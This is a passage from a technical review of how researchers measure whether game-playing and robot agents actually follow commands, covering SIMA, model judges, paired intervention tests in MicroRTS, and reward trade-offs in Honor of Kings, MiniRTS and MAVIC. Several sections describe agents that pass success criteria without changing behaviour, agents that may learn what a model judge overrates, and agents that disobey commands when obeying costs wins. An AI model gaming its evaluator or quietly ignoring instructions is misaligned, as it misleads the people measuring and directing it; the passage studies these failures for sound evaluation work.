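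The 11% shows how often behaviour passes just by being plausible, and SIMA's 23-point lead is good evidence that it used its instructions. The human score suggests that 100% is not a realistic target with these rules and time limits. The researchers add that judges disagree about some ambiguous tasks. The agent without language was a separately trained network, so the test doesn't show what SIMA itself would have done without an instruction.

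*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the successor, which is built on Google's Gemini model. The new agent roughly doubled the original's success rate and came close to human players, on both the human-judged tasks and the automatically scored ones. Five people independently rated each human-judged recording, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. It also reports no comparison with an agent that received no instruction, so the doubling could reflect better understanding of instructions, better control of the games, or both.

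The report does include Gemini models without the game training, which succeeded in 3.2% and 7.0% of the automatically scored tasks. These results can't replace the missing comparison, because the models received the instructions but had difficulty controlling the games. An agent that plays well and receives no instruction might pass far more often. Two changes to the automatic tests should at least reduce lucky passes. Some tasks now require the on-screen text that signals success to stay visible for several seconds, and others limit the number of actions the agent may take after finishing.

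One demonstration comes closer to testing the effect of the instruction itself. A user told a combination of SIMA 2 and a larger Gemini model to do the opposite of each order that followed. It went left when told to go right, and opened the inventory when told to close it. An agent that acted only on habit would be unlikely to reverse a series of orders correctly. But this was one chosen example, so it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed.

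### Models that judge recorded play

Human judging is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have AI models watch the recordings. *SWE-Game* (2026) measured how accurate this is for a related task, checking whether games written by coding agents work as intended. People labelled 1,200 statements about 100 games as correct or defective. A model that watched video caught 75.4% of the defects, while programs that ran the game and checked it caught 94.3%. The average of the accuracy on correct statements and the accuracy on defective ones was 78.4% for the video judge and 92.6% for the programs.

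If a video judge missed disobedience equally often, an agent that never obeyed would get a success rate of about 25%, so the judge's scores need the same correction as a classifier's.

*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with human raters. Its benchmark covers 5,734 small games and measures progress, not whether the agent did what it was told. The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, is used to check whether certain events are visible in the gameplay video, such as a rising score or a new area. A fixed rule then converts the results into a level from 0 (no progress) to 4 (game completed). Six people rated 60 of the videos without knowing which model was playing.

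The six people agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.624), and the judge agreed with them a little less. Adding the judge as a seventh rater lowered alpha to 0.605, but that small drop understates the difference because 15 of the 21 pairs of raters are still pairs of people. If the disagreement expected by chance stayed the same, alpha for the six pairs that include the judge would be about 0.56.

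Varghese and colleagues also report that the judge was within one level of a human rating in 90.4% of comparisons, while two people were within one level of each other in 93.0%. Agreement within one level is easier to reach than it sounds. In the larger of the benchmark's two game collections, the average score was below 1 for every type of game. If most of the 60 videos also belonged at levels 0 to 2, a judge that always answered 1 would be within one level nearly every time. The choice of judge still matters, since two of the other models tested reached only 77.3% and 81.2%.

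The same two-step design could work for commands. An evaluator could ask a model whether the agent's army crossed the middle of the map and which side attacked first, then apply a published rule to the answers to decide whether the agent played aggressively. People can check each answer against the recording, although someone still has to decide which events count as aggression.

The SIMA Team used Gemini to judge whether the agent followed instructions. Gemini scores a recording from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as success. The researchers adjusted Gemini's prompt until its scores matched people's preferences between pairs of recordings in a small set, but they don't report how well it agreed with people on other recordings. They then used the scores to train SIMA 2 in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game it had not trained on. At first the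 agent passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training it passed all of them, with a higher average score than experienced human players.

The same judge guided the training and measured the result, so the agent may partly have learned behaviour that the judge overrates. A related experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's scores. The agent received similar training on tasks that Gemini proposed, and people then instructed it by hand. It got much further through the game than the untrained version, and built a shelter within an hour.

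## Testing whether the command changes what the agent does

An agent that ignores its commands can have the same success rate as one that usually obeys them. Suppose a strategist orders DEFEND in 80% of windows and ATTACK in the other 20%, and the agent always does one or the other. An agent that always defends carries out every DEFEND and no ATTACK, so its success rate is 0.80. An agent that carries out 80% of the orders of each type has the same success rate.

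The response can. For a command c and a reference command c₀, issued in the same situations, it is

response = E[Y | c] − E[Y | c₀],

where Y is a measure of behaviour and E is its average when the evaluator issues that command. Let Y be 1 if the agent defends and 0 if it attacks, with DEFEND as the command and ATTACK as the reference. The agent that always defends has a response of 1 − 1 = 0, and the other has a response of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

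Mutual information also separates the two agents. It measures, in bits, how much knowing the command C reduces uncertainty about the behaviour B:

I(C; B) = Σ p(c, b) · log₂[ p(c, b) / (p(c) · p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of command and behaviour. If the agent always defends, the command reveals nothing about its behaviour and the result is 0. The other agent defends in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of all windows, and its mutual information is 0.18 bits. An agent that always obeyed would reach 0.72 bits with this mix of commands.

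If the strategist issued both commands equally often, the mutual information would rise from 0.18 to 0.28 bits, while the response would still be 0.6. Mutual information also doesn't show the direction of the effect, so an agent that does the opposite of its orders 80% of the time also gets 0.18 bits, although its response is −0.6. Mutual information is more useful when the behaviour has no natural scale, such as which of six buildings the agent constructs next.

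### Commands that match behaviour by coincidence

Like a classifier's accuracy, the success rate and the mutual information are weak evidence that an agent follows commands if a strategist chose those commands. Suppose the agent is losing in half of all windows, and it defends when it is losing and attacks otherwise, whatever the command. The strategist reads the same game and commands DEFEND in 90% of the losing windows and ATTACK in 90% of the others. The success rate is then 90% and the mutual information is 0.53 bits, almost three times that of the agent that usually obeys, even though changing the command in any window would not change what this agent does.

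In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained two agents to play simple games in which they exchanged messages and then each picked an action. An agent's message predicted its own next action, which looked like communication. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced each message with a random one before the other agent could read it. In the smallest games, the mutual information between the message an agent sent and its action was still 0.198, compared with 0.202 when messages were delivered intact. The link came from network layers that the messages and actions shared, and it almost vanished (0.028) when separate networks produced them.

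Lowe and colleagues tested whether messages had any influence by changing the message within a single game, keeping everything else fixed, and recording how the other agent's action probabilities changed. The message made practically no difference in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

Pooling situations can also hide a real effect. Suppose the order SWITCH sends the army to the other side of the map and STAY keeps it in place. If half the armies start in the north and half in the south, half end up in the north under either order. The pooled mutual information between the order and the army's final side is 0, and so is the average response, although every army obeyed. The evaluator has to compare the two orders within each starting position, or choose a measure such as whether the army changed sides.

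*CAST* (2025) applies the same condition to training data for robots. Instructions should correlate with actions even when the observation is the same, so the method pairs one observation with several instructions, each with its own action.

### Choosing the reference command

Comparing an agent's behavior with and without a command can mislead, because a network that received a command at every training step may behave oddly without one. Lowe and colleagues warn that setting messages to zero can make a network fail even if the messages contained no useful information. The drop in performance could then be mistaken for evidence that the agent had been using them.

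Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested robot policies with missing instructions and with different ones. They first ran the policies on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, with and without the instruction. Then they gave instructions for 50 other feasible tasks in LIBERO scenes, and counted how often each policy completed the new task and how often it completed the one it had practised there:

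| Policy | Practised task, instruction given | Practised task, no instruction | New instruction: did new task | New instruction: did practised task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The low rates for new tasks could partly reflect a lack of skill, since the policies had little or no practice at them. The last column is better evidence that the policies ignored the instruction, because it shows the robot completing the practised task when told to do something else.

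The blank instruction probably disrupted π0 in addition to removing information, so the 76-point fall in its success may overstate how much it depends on language. When the instruction named a different task, π0 still completed the practised one in 45.0% of episodes, more than twice as often as with no instruction, though the two tests use different sets of tasks and the figures aren't strictly comparable. A command from the training vocabulary is a safer reference than a blank one, and it tests the same network, unlike SIMA's comparison with a separately trained agent.

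The choice of reference also determines which part of the behaviour the test covers. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 in 100 fixed scenes with six objects each, changing only the instruction. The robot reached the named object in 74% of scenes, and when the instruction named a different visible object, it reached that one in 72%. If it approached only one object per episode, it reached the original object in at most 28% of scenes after the change, a drop of at least 46 percentage points. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the robot still reached for something in 99% of scenes and lifted something in 66%. The instruction therefore influenced which object the robot chose, but had little effect on whether it picked one up.

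### The MicroRTS intervention test

Leenders and colleagues tested the response of their MicroRTS agent after training had brought all 16 success rates to between 0.75 and 1.00. They proceeded as follows:

1. They froze the network, so that it stopped learning, and removed the strategist.
2. They started every game with the commands STABILIZE, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY.
3. Between ticks 250 and 900, as soon as the agent had a base, a barracks, four workers and a soldier, the program installed new commands. In the reference games these were HOLD, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY. In each of the other games, the program changed one of the four to GROW, HEAVY, RANGED, OFFENSE or HARASS.
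4. The program kept the new commands in force, so nothing else about the orders changed.
5. Each game had a reference game with the same seed, the number that starts the random number generators.
6. The researchers compared physical quantities over the next 300 ticks, or over the whole window if a game ended sooner.

Eight seeds, six settings and three opponents make 144 games. Ten ended or stalled before the switch, which left 134. Army position runs from 0 at the agent's own base to 1 at the enemy's. The last column applies the pass-or-fail criteria from training to the same games.

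| Command (reference) | Success rate in training | Measure | Reference | Command | Response (95% interval) | Criterion met in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW (HOLD) | 0.82 | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 | +1.32 (1.00 to 1.68) | 15 of 23 |
| HEAVY (LIGHT) | 0.75 | Heavy share of new soldiers | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) | 14 of 20 |
| RANGED (LIGHT) | 0.80 | Ranged share of new soldiers | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) | 19 of 23 |
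| OFFENSE (DEFENSE) | 0.79 | Army position | 0.469 | 0.463 | −0.006 (−0.017 to 0.006) | 3 of 23 |
| HARASS (ECON_ONLY) | 0.79 | Share of workers in enemy half | 0.109 | 0.088 | −0.021 (−0.067 to 0.023) | 15 of 22 |

The agent changed its production completely on request, but OFFENSE did not move its army forward and HARASS did not move its workers forward. The intervals for these two commands rule out average effects larger than 0.07 in either direction.

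The success rates in the last column are a poor guide to whether a command changed what the agent did. The agent met the criterion in 65% of games for GROW, 70% for HEAVY and 68% for HARASS, although two of those commands had a large effect and the third had none. HEAVY scored only 70% because some games ended too soon.

The production commands also changed who won. Against coacAI, the winner of the 2020 MicroRTS competition, the agent won all eight reference games with light soldiers and lost all eight with heavy ones. Against obiBotKenobi, another competition bot, it won all seven reference games but only one of eight with ranged soldiers. According to one sentence in the paper, RANGED does badly against coacAI, but that appears to be a slip, since the agent won all eight RANGED games against that bot.

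The GROW result of 1.32 could come from GROW adding workers, from HOLD preventing them, or from both, because HOLD forbids new workers except as replacements. HOLD certainly has some effect. In separate games where the agent kept the same commands throughout, it never had more than four workers in 95% of the HOLD games, while its median peak under GROW was six. A test that adds a neutral economy command as a second reference could show how much of the 1.32 comes from each command.

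A slow reaction probably doesn't explain the result for OFFENSE, even though the main measurement covers only 300 ticks and the agent has 600 evaluable ticks to carry out the command. The researchers also scored how offensive and how defensive the army's positions were until the window closed, up to 900 ticks after the switch, and OFFENSE made practically no difference to those scores either.

### Why commands with good scores had no effect

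Leenders and colleagues give three reasons why a command can reach its target success rate without changing anything:

- **Favourable situations.** The system issues OFFENSE only once the agent has a soldier, so it mostly judges the command where the criterion is easy to meet. In mid-game positions that the researchers set up with six units, the agent met the criterion in 8 of 8 windows, but its army advanced just as far under every other posture command. In the test games against coacAI, where the switch came soon after the opening, it met the criterion in 0 of 8.
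- **Default behaviour.** DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY describe what the agent does anyway when it plays to win. HARASS is similar, since the agent met its criterion in 15 of 22 test games although the order sent no extra workers forward.
- **Lack of practice.** A command without effect wins no more games than the default, so the strategist seldom picks it. In the last tenth of training, OFFENSE appeared in 3% of the strategist's plans against coacAI.

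Training did not correct these problems because of how it weights the reward for following each command. A command's weight rises when its success rate is below 0.8 and falls when it is above. By the end of training, the weight was 0.83 for LIGHT but only 0.06 for HARASS, close to the minimum of 0.05. Because HARASS was scoring well, the agent was getting almost no reward for following it.

The rules for switching commands also help explain the lack of practice. The posture slot has to begin on DEFENSE because the agent has no soldiers at the start of a game. The strategist then changes a command only if it predicts that the change will raise the chance of winning by more than 0.03, and a command that has no effect can't do that. The agent still got some practice, because at least 40% of training games used randomly generated command schedules instead.

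The researchers did not apply the HARASS rule to the reference games. A similar pass rate under ECON_ONLY would have confirmed that the agent passes without the order, as the default-behaviour explanation predicts. The researchers recommend basing the success rates in training on paired comparisons like those in the test, so that the agent gets credit only for changing its behaviour. They have not yet trained an agent this way.

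### What the design of the network guarantees

The perfect response to HEAVY and RANGED is partly built in. When a barracks is about to train a soldier, a separate part of the network chooses among the three soldier types. Its only input is the composition command. If the command names one type, this part adds fixed amounts to the scores of the requested type and the others. The probabilities depend exponentially on the scores, so if the added amounts differ by 5, for example, the requested type becomes e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as another type whose score was otherwise equal. Further training directly taught this part of the network to follow the command.

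This part of the network never receives the state of the game, so it can't use the shortcut Li and colleagues described. The design also makes the composition commands more like the *Brood War* bot's scripted build orders than a learned skill, though the agent still has to learn to build a barracks and decide when to train soldiers. The response to GROW is better evidence that the agent learned to obey, since the part of the network that chooses to train a worker also receives the state of the game.

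Posture commands would be harder to build in. A soldier's type is a single choice, whereas an attack consists of many moves by many units, and the right moves depend on where the enemy is.

### How far the results extend

The test covers one trained network on one map, with the whole map visible to the agent. Another training run with the same settings might produce an agent that follows OFFENSE and ignores GROW, and the intervals don't include this uncertainty. The test also leaves out seven commands, including SPLIT and FLANK.

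Only the games against coacAI were true pairs, with both games identical up to the switch in all 40 comparisons. The other two opponents act randomly from the first tick, so the game state at the switch matched in only 1 of 36 pairs against droplet and none of the 31 against obiBotKenobi. These comparisons are still fair on average, because the agent plays under the same commands in both games until the switch, but the differing positions add noise.

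Games of unequal length may also distort the count of new workers. If one game of a pair ends within 300 ticks, the measurement covers the whole window of each, and the agent has more time to train workers in the longer game. The difference in length matters less for shares and positions than for counts.

### What eight games can show

The intervals for HEAVY and RANGED run from 1.00 to 1.00, as if there were no uncertainty. Leenders and colleagues calculated them with a bootstrap, which draws random samples from the observed pairs, with replacement, and records how much the average varies. If every pair has a difference of exactly 1, every sample averages 1 and the interval has no width.

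*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the same problem in tests of language models. The usual 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), also has zero width when the observed rate p̂ is 0 or 1. In the paper's simulations, both methods gave intervals that were too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 test questions, the usual interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

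For a yes-or-no result they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

When all n trials succeed, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84). The agent succeeded in 8 of 8 trials under OFFENSE in the mid-game positions, which gives a lower limit of 8/11.84 ≈ 0.68, so the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 68%. For 0 successes in 8 trials, the upper limit is 0.32.

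A small sample can still establish a large difference. If heavy and light soldiers were equally good against coacAI, a split as extreme as eight wins for one type and eight losses for the other would occur by chance about once in 6,400 tests. For the soldier types, there are at least 19 usable pairs per command, and the agent trained only the requested type in every one. Treating each pair as a yes-or-no trial gives a lower limit of 19/22.84 ≈ 0.83 on the rate at which it does so.

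The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Bowyer and colleagues point out that several questions about the same text don't count as separate evidence the way unrelated questions do, and the same is true of nearly identical games. In the MicroRTS study, 100 games between a comparison agent and the bot TMA played out in only six different ways. If eight successes were all copies of one game, the lower limit would be 1/4.84 ≈ 0.21, so an evaluator should check how many of the games differ.

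### A score that changes when the behaviour does not

Researchers can also mistake a change in the score for a change in behaviour. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues trained three simulated agents to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. A language model turned an operator's instruction, such as a request to avoid collisions, into weights for five features of the team's behaviour, including coverage, collisions and speed. These weights determined an extra reward.

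After training, the researchers froze the agents and tested ten instructions for 100 episodes each. The success rate was 0.85 and the collision rate 0.22 for all ten. These rates had to be identical because the agents never see the instruction, which affects only the reward. The reward for the task itself was also the same every time, at −31.74. The total reward including the extra part ranged from −31.20 to −30.43 because the different weights gave different scores to the same behaviour.

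Keddouri and colleagues report that the agents showed no adaptation in this test. Someone who saw only the total rewards might have concluded that they had adapted. A success rate can mislead in the same way because its criterion changes with the command, so an agent that does the same thing under ATTACK and DEFEND gets two different scores. The MicroRTS test avoids this problem by measuring the same physical quantity under both commands.

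The researchers then let the agents continue learning for 5,000 episodes under one of three fixed instructions: to rush to the landmarks, to avoid collisions, or to coordinate as a team. Success fell from 80.0% to between 0% and 0.5% under all three. The extra training had a large effect, but the success rates differed by at most half a point between instructions. These figures contain no sign that the agents did what each instruction asked.

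### Keeping the paired games comparable

Using the same seed for both games of a pair can make the test more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the rule for n pairs:

Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) · Cov(Y₁, Y₀),

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the results of the two games with the same seed. If a seed that leads to a high result under one command tends to do so under the other, the covariance is positive and pairing helps. If the results are unrelated it makes no difference, and if they move in opposite directions it makes the estimate worse.

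As an invented example, an evaluator plays 100 mid-game positions once with ATTACK and once with DEFENSE, and notes whether the army crosses the middle of the map:

| | Crosses under DEFENSE | Stays back under DEFENSE |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses under ATTACK | 45 | 15 |
| Stays back under ATTACK | 5 | 35 |

The army crosses in 60 of 100 games under ATTACK and 50 of 100 under DEFENSE, a response of 10 percentage points. Analysing the games as pairs gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 19 points. If the games were unpaired, the same totals would give an interval of about −4 to 24 points, which includes zero. The evaluator would need about 260 unpaired games per command to match the precision of the 100 pairs.

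Sharma found much larger gains in a simulated economy, where most correlations between paired results were above 0.9. But two games with the same seed can stop having the same luck. A game program usually takes its random numbers from one list, so if one agent trains an extra soldier who uses up a number, every later event in that game gets a different number. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) describes how to fix this by attaching each random number to an event instead of to a place in the list. A given attack by a given unit would then have the same luck in both games, whatever else had happened. The paper also shows by counterexample that such matching doesn't always reduce the variance.

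When a game can't be restarted from a saved position, researchers can replay recorded inputs instead. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), a study of robot policies, records a policy's inputs during one successful run, then feeds them to the policy again with different instructions and the same starting noise, without carrying out the resulting actions. The states match exactly, and the method needs no new games. But this replay shows only what the agent would do next in states it reached under the original instruction. Small changes in each move could add up to an attack or have no overall effect, and only continuing the game would show which.

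### A procedure for testing a command

An evaluator who can save and reload games can test a command in the following way:

1. Choose a reference command that the agent met in training and that should lead to different behaviour. If both commands push the same quantity in opposite directions, as GROW and HOLD do, add a neutral one.
2. Choose a physical measure that doesn't depend on which command is in force, such as the army's position after 300 ticks. Decide in advance how large a change would matter in practice.
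3. Save positions from many different games, opponents and stages of play, all of which allow both commands. Include enough positions in which the agent is not already doing what the command asks. If the army is at the enemy's base in 90% of them, ATTACK can raise that share by 10 points at most.
4. Freeze the agent and switch off the strategist. Play on from each position under each command, changing nothing else and using the same seeds.
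5. Check in the logs that the two games of each pair are identical up to the switch. Use the same length of play for both, and report how many games ended early.
6. Subtract the reference result from the command result within each pair, then average the differences. Look at the individual differences as well, because opposite reactions in different positions can cancel out.
7. Calculate the interval from the pairs, and count near-identical games as one. If the differences vary as much as in the example above, an interval of ±5 percentage points takes about 290 pairs.
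8. Apply the command's pass-or-fail criterion to the reference games too. If the agent passes about as often there, its success rate mostly reflects what it does without the command.
9. Repeat the test on several separately trained copies of the agent before drawing conclusions about the training method.

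## Following commands and winning games

An agent that follows every command will lose games if the commands are bad. In MicroRTS, obeying HEAVY instead of LIGHT turned eight wins against coacAI into eight losses. How much a command hurts depends on the opponent. Leenders and colleagues had their trained network play 5,760 games with its commands fixed from start to finish, counting a draw as half a win. Under RANGED, it scored 1.00 against coacAI but 0.11 against obiBotKenobi. Under HOLD, which stops it from training extra workers, it averaged 0.49 over twelve opponents, compared with about 0.80 under the other three economy commands.

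The two goals also compete during training, since both rewards count towards one total.

### The *Honor of Kings* reward-weight experiment

Gao and colleagues measured this competition directly. Their agents earn the game reward plus α times the reward for approaching the commanded place. The researchers trained versions of the network with different values of α and recorded the share of commands each version completed and its win rate against the version with α = 0.

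As α increased, completion rose gradually and could get close to 100%. The win rate rose at first and then fell rapidly. Gao and colleagues say it fell because a commanded place is not always the best destination, and going there can get the agent killed. They don't explain the early rise. The commands came from a network trained to predict where players from the top 1% would go next, so moderate obedience may have sent agents to useful places they would otherwise have missed.

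They chose α = 16, and at that weight the agent completed 82% of its commands and won about half of its games against the strongest existing agents. They compare the 82% with a human rate of 80%, but the human figure is the share of moves that strong players finish within 20 seconds. It measures how quickly people reach a place rather than how often they follow commands, and a longer window would have raised it. Some of the agent's 82% is probably default behaviour, since an agent with α = 0 would also go to some of the commanded places. The agent would probably lose more games at the same completion rate if a weaker player gave the commands.

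### A bonus, a minimum success rate, or a choice

With a weighted bonus like this one, the designer sets α and finds out only after training which success rate and win rate it produces. Leenders and colleagues object that such a bonus trades off directly against winning. They set a minimum success rate instead. With J for the expected game reward and ρ_c for the success rate of command c, the aim is to

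maximise J subject to ρ_c ≥ 0.8 for every command c.

The training program pursues this aim by giving each command its own weight λ_c, called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of play, it updates the weight by

λ_c ← λ_c + 0.01 · (0.8 − ρ̄_c),

and keeps the result between 0.05 and 1. Here ρ̄_c is a running average of the success rate, in which the newest round counts for 10%. Every weight starts at 0.3. If a command's average stays at 0.6, its weight grows by 0.002 per update and reaches the maximum after 350 of the run's roughly 8,370 updates. If the average then rises to 0.9, the weight shrinks by 0.001 per update. The program skips the update when a round contains fewer than five judged windows for the command. If a command stays below target with a weight near the maximum for 100 updates and doesn't improve, the program drops its weight to 0.05 until it does, so that a command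 the agent can't learn doesn't take over the training.

The constraint is still a bonus at any given moment, so it still competes with winning. But the designer now chooses a success rate, which is easier to interpret than a weight, and difficult commands get more weight than easy ones. The target also gives the agent some freedom to disobey. Suppose the target is 80%, and obeying lowers the chance of winning by 1 percentage point in 80 of 100 windows and by 20 points in the other 20. An agent that obeys only in the first 80 meets the target exactly and lowers its chance of winning by an average of 0.8 points per window, compared with 4.8 if it always obeyed. The 80% success rate would not show that the agent disobeys whenever obeying would greatly reduce its chance of winning.

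The complete *Honor of Kings* system makes this freedom explicit, because its agents choose between their own commands and those of their teammates. The network that estimates the value of each command counts game reward earned after reaching the place double, since walking to the dragon is pointless if nobody kills it. Gao and colleagues tested several ways of selecting, in 600 games each against WuKong, the strongest earlier agent:

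| Which command each agent follows | Games won |
|---|---|
| Its own | 49.2% |
| The one with the highest estimated value | 57.8% |
| The nearest one | 39.5% |
| A random one | 18.5% |

All four teams carry out commands with the same network, so the differences in their results come from which commands they follow. The random team performed very poorly even though every command came from the network that imitates top players. A command that is sensible for one player can be bad for a teammate on the other side of the map.

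If an agent chooses which commands to follow, evaluators need to measure how often it accepts a command and how often it completes the ones it accepts. A low acceptance rate may reflect good judgment or poor estimates. When Gao and colleagues removed the part of the network that processes regions of the map, the response rate fell by 20%, and they conclude that the agent was missing some highly valuable commands. An evaluator can check refusals by saving the positions where they occur and playing on from each one twice, once with the agent's own choice and once with the refused command imposed. If the agent wins more games with the commands imposed, it refuses too often.

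### Grounded Reinforcement Learning in MiniRTS

In *Honor of Kings*, a program can check whether an agent reached a place. For an instruction such as "defend", researchers have often used recordings of people following orders as the standard. The MiniRTS recordings of Hu and colleagues contain about 76,000 instructions, an average of 14 per game. The player who gave the instructions could warn a partner who didn't follow them precisely. New players had to pass a test in which scripts compared their actions with simple instructions, such as building a barracks.

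Hu and colleagues report two other measures for their trained networks. The first is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the network gives the recorded human actions a higher probability. It was 3.15 for a network that received no instructions and 2.88 for the best one that did. This makes the recorded actions about 31% more probable (e^0.27), so the instructions helped to predict what people did. The second is the win rate. With another network writing its instructions, the best network won 57.9% of its games against the one without instructions, lost 30.5% and drew the rest. That result depends on the quality of the instructions as well as on how well the network followed them. Hu and colleagues also noticed that the best network sometimes acted without instructions, which they attribute partly to imitating people who did the same.

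*Grounded Reinforcement Learning* starts from the problem that the people in these recordings often played badly. Its agent should win more than they did while still following commands as they would. The method, called RED, maximises the win rate in games without commands, subject to a limit on the imitation loss:

E[ −log π(a | o, c) ] ≤ δ,

where o is what the agent sees, c the command, a the recorded human action, and the average runs over the recordings. The researchers allowed a loss at most 10% higher than that of an agent trained purely by imitation. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent learns by reinforcement to win without commands. In the second, it imitates the human recordings together with an equal amount of its own winning play.

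The limit is looser than it sounds, because the loss is around 3 and a 10% increase is therefore about 0.3, which lets the typical probability of the human action fall by about a quarter (e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74). Since the limit applies to the average, the agent can depart a long way from human behaviour under some commands if it stays close under others. RED differed most from people under "attack" and "defend" commands and least under "mine" and "stop". The paper attributes this to better tactics, but the loss can't distinguish better tactics from disobedience. An agent can also have a low loss without using the command in situations that make the command obvious. The paper calls the imitation loss a potentially very misleading signal of whether the agent follows commands, and uses win rates as an approximate measure instead.

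The opponent was a script that picks one type of soldier and keeps attacking with it. MiniRTS has a rock-paper-scissors structure in which, for example, cavalry beats swordsmen, so one program could order the best counter to the opponent's army and another the worst. The researchers compared RED with four other agents. One trained only to win after starting from imitation. Another, called Switch, used pure imitation whenever it received a command and the win-only agent's policy otherwise. The third, Joint, added the imitation loss to the reward with a fixed weight, which amounts to a bonus for following. The fourth, IRL (inverse reinforcement learning), added a reward for following that it had learned from the recordings. The win rates come from 1,200 games for each test, repeated with three random seeds. The figures for meaningless words, in which an "unknown word" symbol replaces every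 word, come from the supplement to *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*:

| Commands | Win-only | IRL | Switch | Joint | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best counter | 89.3% | 57.3% | 78.7% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| None | 57.5% | 45.6% | 57.5% | 51.8% | 57.8% |
| Random | 53.3% | 47.9% | 12.3% | 32.3% | 29.8% |
| Meaningless words | 56.3% | 41.9% | 17.8% | 21.0% | 24.7% |
| Worst counter | 15.9% | 35.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

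RED has the highest win rate with good commands and loses almost every game with the worst ones, which is strong evidence that it builds what it is told to. It also wins as often as the win-only agent when it receives no commands.

The paper also argues that an agent that follows commands should win less often when the commands are random, and it classifies the win-only agent and IRL as ignoring commands because their win rates hardly change. Two results in the table contradict this reasoning. The win-only agent's win rate ranges from 15.9% to 89.3% depending on which soldiers the program orders, so it must respond to many of those orders. In a direct test at the start of the game, it built the ordered unit in 82% to 99% of cases, which the paper attributes to its initial imitation training, suggesting that later commands are harder to follow. RED wins only 24.7% of its games when given meaningless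 words, which is less than with random commands, although meaningless words give it nothing to obey. A lower win rate under random commands may therefore mean only that odd input disrupts the agent's play.

Thirty students also played with four of the agents and ranked them by how well each followed commands. The average ranks were 2.3 for RED, 2.4 for Switch, 2.5 for Joint and 2.8 for the win-only agent. Random ranking would give each agent an average of about 2.5. The differences are small, and the researchers suspect that many students favoured whichever agent they had tried first. When the students tried to win, the win-only agent did about as well as RED, despite ranking worst for following commands.

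The supplement also reports results for Joint with different weights on the imitation loss. As the weight rose from 0 to 2, the win rate without commands fell from 57.5% to 48.4%, while the win rate with the best counters stayed between 87.8% and 90.2%. Adjusting the weight during training, as Leenders and colleagues do, raised Joint's win rate without commands from 51.8% to 57.7%. Keeping the weight fixed therefore explains at least part of Joint's lower win rate without commands.

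### Commands that interrupt a team

A reward for following can also spoil how the agents play when nobody is giving commands. Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in simulated teams whose members receive instructions at random moments while working on a task. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of a situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. If an instruction c arrives with probability β at the next step, the value of a situation s without an instruction (written ∅) is

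V(s, ∅) = E[ r + γ( β·V(s′, c) + (1 − β)·V(s′, ∅) ) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next situation and γ a discount on later rewards. A possible future instruction therefore affects what the agent does now.

Suppose fetching a tomato leads to 10 points for a cook if no instruction arrives and −20 if someone then forbids tomatoes. Avoiding the tomato leads to 4 points either way. If the instruction arrives 30% of the time, fetching the tomato leads to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average, so the cook learns to avoid it even when tomatoes are allowed.

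The method, MAVIC, removes this effect. Whenever the instruction changes from c to c′ during training, MAVIC replaces the value of the next situation under c′ with its value under c. In the example, fetching the tomato is then worth 10, as it would be if no instruction came. A separate estimate covers situations where the instruction is in force. One drawback is that the agents no longer learn to prepare for instructions, though a commander might sometimes want them to.

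Lin and colleagues measured the return (total reward) without instructions, and the share of instructions followed when instructions arrived. They compared MAVIC with ordinary instruction rewards and with training on each instruction in separate episodes. The last row is a team that never received instructions:

| Training | Cooking: return | Followed | Box pushing: return | Followed | Warehouse: return | Followed |
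|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIC | 122 | 99% | 288 | 99% | 439 | 93% |
| Ordinary rewards | 4 | 93% | 271 | 5% | 359 | 92% |
| Separate episodes | 104 | 99% | 268 | 6% | 454 | 86% |
| No instructions | 152 | – | 290 | – | 474 | – |

With ordinary rewards, agents in the cooking game avoided the tomato and the left cutting board even when both were allowed, and never finished a dish. In box pushing, the agents ignored the instruction, which would have meant giving up a reward of 300 for the big box. MAVIC was the only method that did reasonably well on both measures in all three games. Its return in the cooking game was still 20% below that of the team without instructions, although Lin and colleagues write that it eliminates the trade-off.

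The returns also don't show how many points a team loses by obeying, because the researchers measured them without giving instructions. Even a well-trained team will lose the points for the box if it follows "don't push the box". In a further warehouse test, a variant of MAVIC that removed the value under the new instruction but put nothing in its place had almost the same return as MAVIC without instructions, 420 against 423. When instructions interrupted the work, the variant completed only 4.4% of episodes, while MAVIC completed 96.9%.

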